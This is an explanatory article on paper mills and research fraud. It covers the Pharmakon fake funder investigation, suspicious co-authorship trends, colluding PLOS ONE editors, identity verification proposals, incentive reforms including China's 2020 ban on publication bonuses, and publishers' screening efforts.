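*Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes one such investigation. In March 2022, an academic complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised their work. Investigators noticed that the paper's corresponding author had used two Hotmail addresses that differed only in a dash and an underscore. The paper also acknowledged a funder, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network in Dhaka, that was missing from a standard register of research organisations.

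The investigators then searched the full text of published papers for the network's name and eventually identified 120 publications in 56 journals, with 312 authors in 40 countries. The publishers included Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. Of the 232 organisations the authors listed as affiliations, 51 were not academic, including hotels and private addresses. The median paper had 41 citations, and only five had none. One graduate student was an author of every paper and had 343 peer reviews on record, far more than most graduate students have.

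The student's university responded quickly, and the student resigned from the programme later that year. Journals have retracted only three of the papers, and the rest carried no notice as of late 2025.

The records don't show which of the 312 authors did anything wrong. About 65% of them published before, during and after the network's active years of 2019 to 2022. Another 24 authors published only in those years, which could fit either a one-time buyer or a student who then left research. McIntosh and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent from the timing.

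Some accounts have also exaggerated how much money the authors gained. Dominy (2026) presents more than $117 million as the proceeds of the fraud in *Authorship-for-Sale*, but that total covers all the grants that 30 of the authors took part in during their careers, including grants from before the network existed. Only nine authors had their first grants during or after their involvement, and those grants were worth about $3.1 million. One author with more than $50 million in funding appears on a single Pharmakon paper, and it is unclear whether he took part knowingly, according to Digital Science's *Taxpayers' money awarded to researchers associated with fictitious network* (2025).

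Pharmakon was also unusually easy to trace because it printed its own name on its papers. The search would have missed a mill that left out the fake funder. McIntosh and Sinclair work for Digital Science, which owns the database they searched, so they have some commercial interest in such investigations.

### Eight authors for a simple table

The CDC WONDER papers had no such label, so Maupin and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers that mentioned the dataset in the title or abstract. The number of these papers grew from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors per paper rose from two to eight, and some papers had as many as 31.

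They mapped which countries' authors published together. Before 2023, only 0.7% of American authors had co-written a paper with someone in Pakistan or India. From 2023 onwards, 52.7% had co-written one with someone in Pakistan and 13.2% with someone in India. Large international teams are odd for this work, because one or two people can download public death statistics and run them through free software. The 40 papers that Maupin and colleagues read closely also followed the same template.

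Paid authorship would explain these patterns, but so might other practices. Junior doctors often need publications to compete for hospital training posts, and some may take courses in which each class produces a paper from a template. Others may invite a colleague at a Western university to be a coauthor so that a paper looks more credible. Maupin and colleagues stress that their results describe a trend and don't prove anything about individual papers, some of which may come from genuine collaborations.

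A journal that treated American and Pakistani co-authors as a warning sign would therefore accuse many honest people. A better sign might be a small core of authors who keep publishing the same kind of paper with changing co-authors. Maupin and colleagues suggest looking for this in future work, but nobody has yet measured how often it would flag an honest group. Such a core also becomes visible only after many papers, so this check would miss the first few.

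### Is a paper's history harder to fake?

Leslie McIntosh, who led the Pharmakon study, compares a paper to a work of art. A forger can copy a painting but will find it much harder to fake its provenance, the records that trace it back to the artist. A paper's provenance includes where its authors work, who funds them, whom they have published with and what they have published before.

The argument is persuasive because a language model can rewrite a manuscript in minutes but can't change records that other organisations already hold. It is hard to give an invented researcher ten years of papers, colleagues and grants. Old records also remain available, so an investigator in 2026 can still trace a group that was publishing in 2019.

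However, a mill doesn't need to invent a history if its customers are real researchers who already have one. It can also borrow somebody else's. Federico Germani, who studies disinformation at the University of Zurich, found his name on a manuscript he had never seen, and could find no trace of the other authors. He suspects that mills add scientists from well-known universities to make their work look credible. Citations are also for sale, and Horizons mentions a price of 1,000 dollars for 100. Provenance is therefore probably harder to fake than text, but parts of it can be faked for little money.

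### Editors who accept each other's papers

Public records can also expose corrupt editors. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article. Richardson and colleagues used these records to check 18,329 editors for unusually high numbers of retracted papers.

Retraction rates vary by year, so the researchers gave each accepted article a probability of retraction based on its publication year. Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles published in a year when journals later retracted 0.5% of that year's articles. The expected number of retractions is 0.5, and the chance of five or more is about one in 6,000. Among 18,000 such editors, about three would have five or more by chance, so the researchers also corrected for the number of editors they tested.

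They repeated the test with articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer, most of which report problems, and then looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often. In all, they flagged 45 of the journal's editors (0.25%). These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. By these figures, the journal retracted about 6% of the articles they handled and 0.2% of those handled by other editors.

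The researchers chose editors partly for their retractions, which explains some of that gap. PLOS ONE may also have investigated those editors' papers more thoroughly once it became suspicious. The links between the editors are better evidence of coordination. Editors in one group, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted.

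Richardson and colleagues also followed a business called ARDA, which advertised guaranteed publication in a list of journals that grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a database that many employers use to decide which papers count, later dropped 33% (13 of 39) of the Scopus journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals in Scopus. When Scopus dropped a group of journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA replaced them with others, a practice the researchers call "journal hopping".

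The number of known suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubled every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of that growth. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected papers the researchers could trace.

### Checking who the authors are

Many paper mills and dishonest authors depend on fake identities. Authors can often suggest reviewers, and a dishonest one may supply an email address for an invented expert and then write the review themselves. STM has proposed a framework for verifying identities to prevent this. According to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025), a journal could ask people to confirm an institutional email address, show a passport or driving licence, or sign in through ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. ORCID profiles can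 also include "trust markers", details that a university or another organisation has confirmed.

These checks would make it harder to invent a reviewer or use a real scientist's name without permission. Nathaniel Gore, who is developing a verification service called opensci.id, told Dominy that selling authorship is low-risk because identities are easy to fabricate.

But people who buy authorship usually want the credit under their own names. They can show a genuine passport, and many have a university email address. In the Pharmakon case, 78% of the listed organisations were research or teaching institutions or verifiable research companies. Verification would make it harder for a buyer to deny involvement later, but it can't show whether that person did any of the work.

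Using publication history to decide whom to trust could also exclude honest people. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Guild and the Gap* (2026), an author with no institutional affiliation describes being rejected by PsyArXiv, a repository for psychology papers. The author argues that if publication history becomes a trust marker, anyone without one is untrusted by definition, whatever their qualifications or the quality of their work.

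Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 authors have no institutional account, and that 2% of each group bought their place on a paper. A journal that turned away everyone without an account would stop 20 buyers and 980 honest authors, and would let through the other 180 buyers.

STM recommends alternative routes for such authors, and slides from ChronosHub list a phone or video call as one option. These routes are fairer, but they take staff time. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026) describes the use of trust markers and government documents as still conceptual and in need of testing. A journal could reasonably save the strictest checks for reviewers and guest editors, because one invented reviewer can help get many papers accepted.

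### Making a bought paper worth less

Reese Richardson, who led the PLOS ONE study, called the race between AI text generators and detectors "an unwinnable game altogether" in an interview with Dominy, and proposed changing the rewards that make people want fake papers. The reasoning is easiest to see from a buyer's point of view. Let *B* be what a published paper is worth to the buyer, *P* its price, *L* the cost of being caught and *q* the chance of being caught, in which case the buyer also loses the benefit. Buying makes financial sense if

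(1 − *q*) × *B* > *P* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose a paper leads to a promotion worth 10,000 dollars, a place on its author list costs 800, and a buyer who is caught loses the promotion and another 10,000. Buying a place pays off on average unless the chance of being caught is above 46%. Richardson and colleagues estimate that journals will eventually retract only about 25% of suspected mill papers, and a retraction doesn't always lead to punishment. If employers changed their rules so that the paper was worth only 1,000 dollars, a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the buyer.

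The same calculation suggests that cheaper text matters less to buyers than the reward. If language models cut the price from 800 dollars to 100, the chance of being caught needed to deter buyers would rise only from 46% to about 50%. Tougher penalties would help more, but Abalkina notes that buying papers and authorship is legal in many countries.

Barnett and Spick want institutions to stop requiring students to publish a paper where one isn't needed, universities to withdraw from league tables that reward high counts, and funders to judge researchers on their five best papers. They also encourage honest researchers to publish protocols and code as evidence of their work. Some funders already limit the number of papers they consider. The Swiss National Science Foundation asks applicants in biology and medicine to list only their four most significant contributions, according to Zimmer and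 Bousquet.

The case for dropping publication requirements is strongest for people whose jobs don't require research. A hospital can judge surgeons on their surgery and would lose almost nothing by no longer requiring them to publish. Choosing between researchers is harder. If 200 people apply for a grant and each submits five papers, spending half an hour on each paper takes 500 hours, while counting publications takes minutes. Judging applicants on five papers would still reward anyone who can buy five convincing ones.

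### Did China's reform reduce fraud?

For many years, Chinese universities paid researchers cash bonuses for publications. In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers and not to hire or promote people based solely on their number of papers or citations, as Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports.

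No study seems to have measured whether this reduced fraud, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. The BMJ classifier flagged growing numbers of cancer papers until 2022, and formulaic NHANES papers, many of them from China, multiplied after that. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which 46.7% of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write theirs, or writing papers for others. Some may have been describing what they did before the reform.

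Retractions are an even weaker test. *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (Mallapaty, 2024) reports more than 17,000 retractions of papers with Chinese co-authors since 2021. But many of these papers may predate the order, because retractions lag years behind publication and those at Hindawi pushed the number up.

The reform may also have changed less than its wording suggests, because an employer can obey a ban on promoting people *solely* by their paper counts and still give the counts a lot of weight. Fei Shu, a research consultant at Hangzhou Dianzi University, told Chemistry World that the only solution is to assess the merit of research instead of counting publications.

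A proper test would compare institutions that changed their rules at different times. Suppose the share of suspected mill papers fell from 10% to 6% at hospitals that dropped their publication requirement, and from 10% to 9% at similar hospitals that kept it. The reform would probably account for about three of the four percentage points. Researchers would need to know when each hospital changed its rules, and they would need a detector that worked equally well before and after the change.

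There is better evidence that rewards affect where mills publish. Adam Day of Clear Skies found that mill papers in one journal fell to almost zero within months after the Chinese Academy of Sciences put the journal on a warning list, according to Plagiarism Today. Day sells a detection service, but his finding matches ARDA's habit of replacing journals that Scopus had dropped. Customers evidently care whether a paper will count toward rewards, but the mills moved to other journals, so these cases don't show that fewer people bought papers.

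### The publishers' reply

Publishers answer that early screening already works. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Times Higher Education that he was hopeful publishers could stay ahead of AI-assisted fraud. His team has tripled to 55 people in recent years, and publishers are working with makers of Western blot equipment on ways to verify results. Screening can stop a manuscript now, while Richardson and colleagues admit that changing the culture of science is slow and that many of the people who would have to change it benefit from the present system.

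A rejected manuscript can go to another journal. If every journal's screening independently caught 90% of mill papers, a paper sent to ten journals in turn would have a 65% chance of getting past at least one screen. Sharing warnings should lower that chance, but publishers hide some of their suspicions from one another, and STM acknowledges that its collaborative schemes cover a limited proportion of the world's thousands of publishers.

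STM also agrees that lasting solutions require changes to how employers and funders evaluate research, so the disagreement is mostly about how much screening can achieve in the meantime. Publishers could help settle it by tracking what happens to the manuscripts they reject. Frontiers, for example, could count how many of the 40,000 manuscripts its integrity unit turned away had appeared in other journals a year later.
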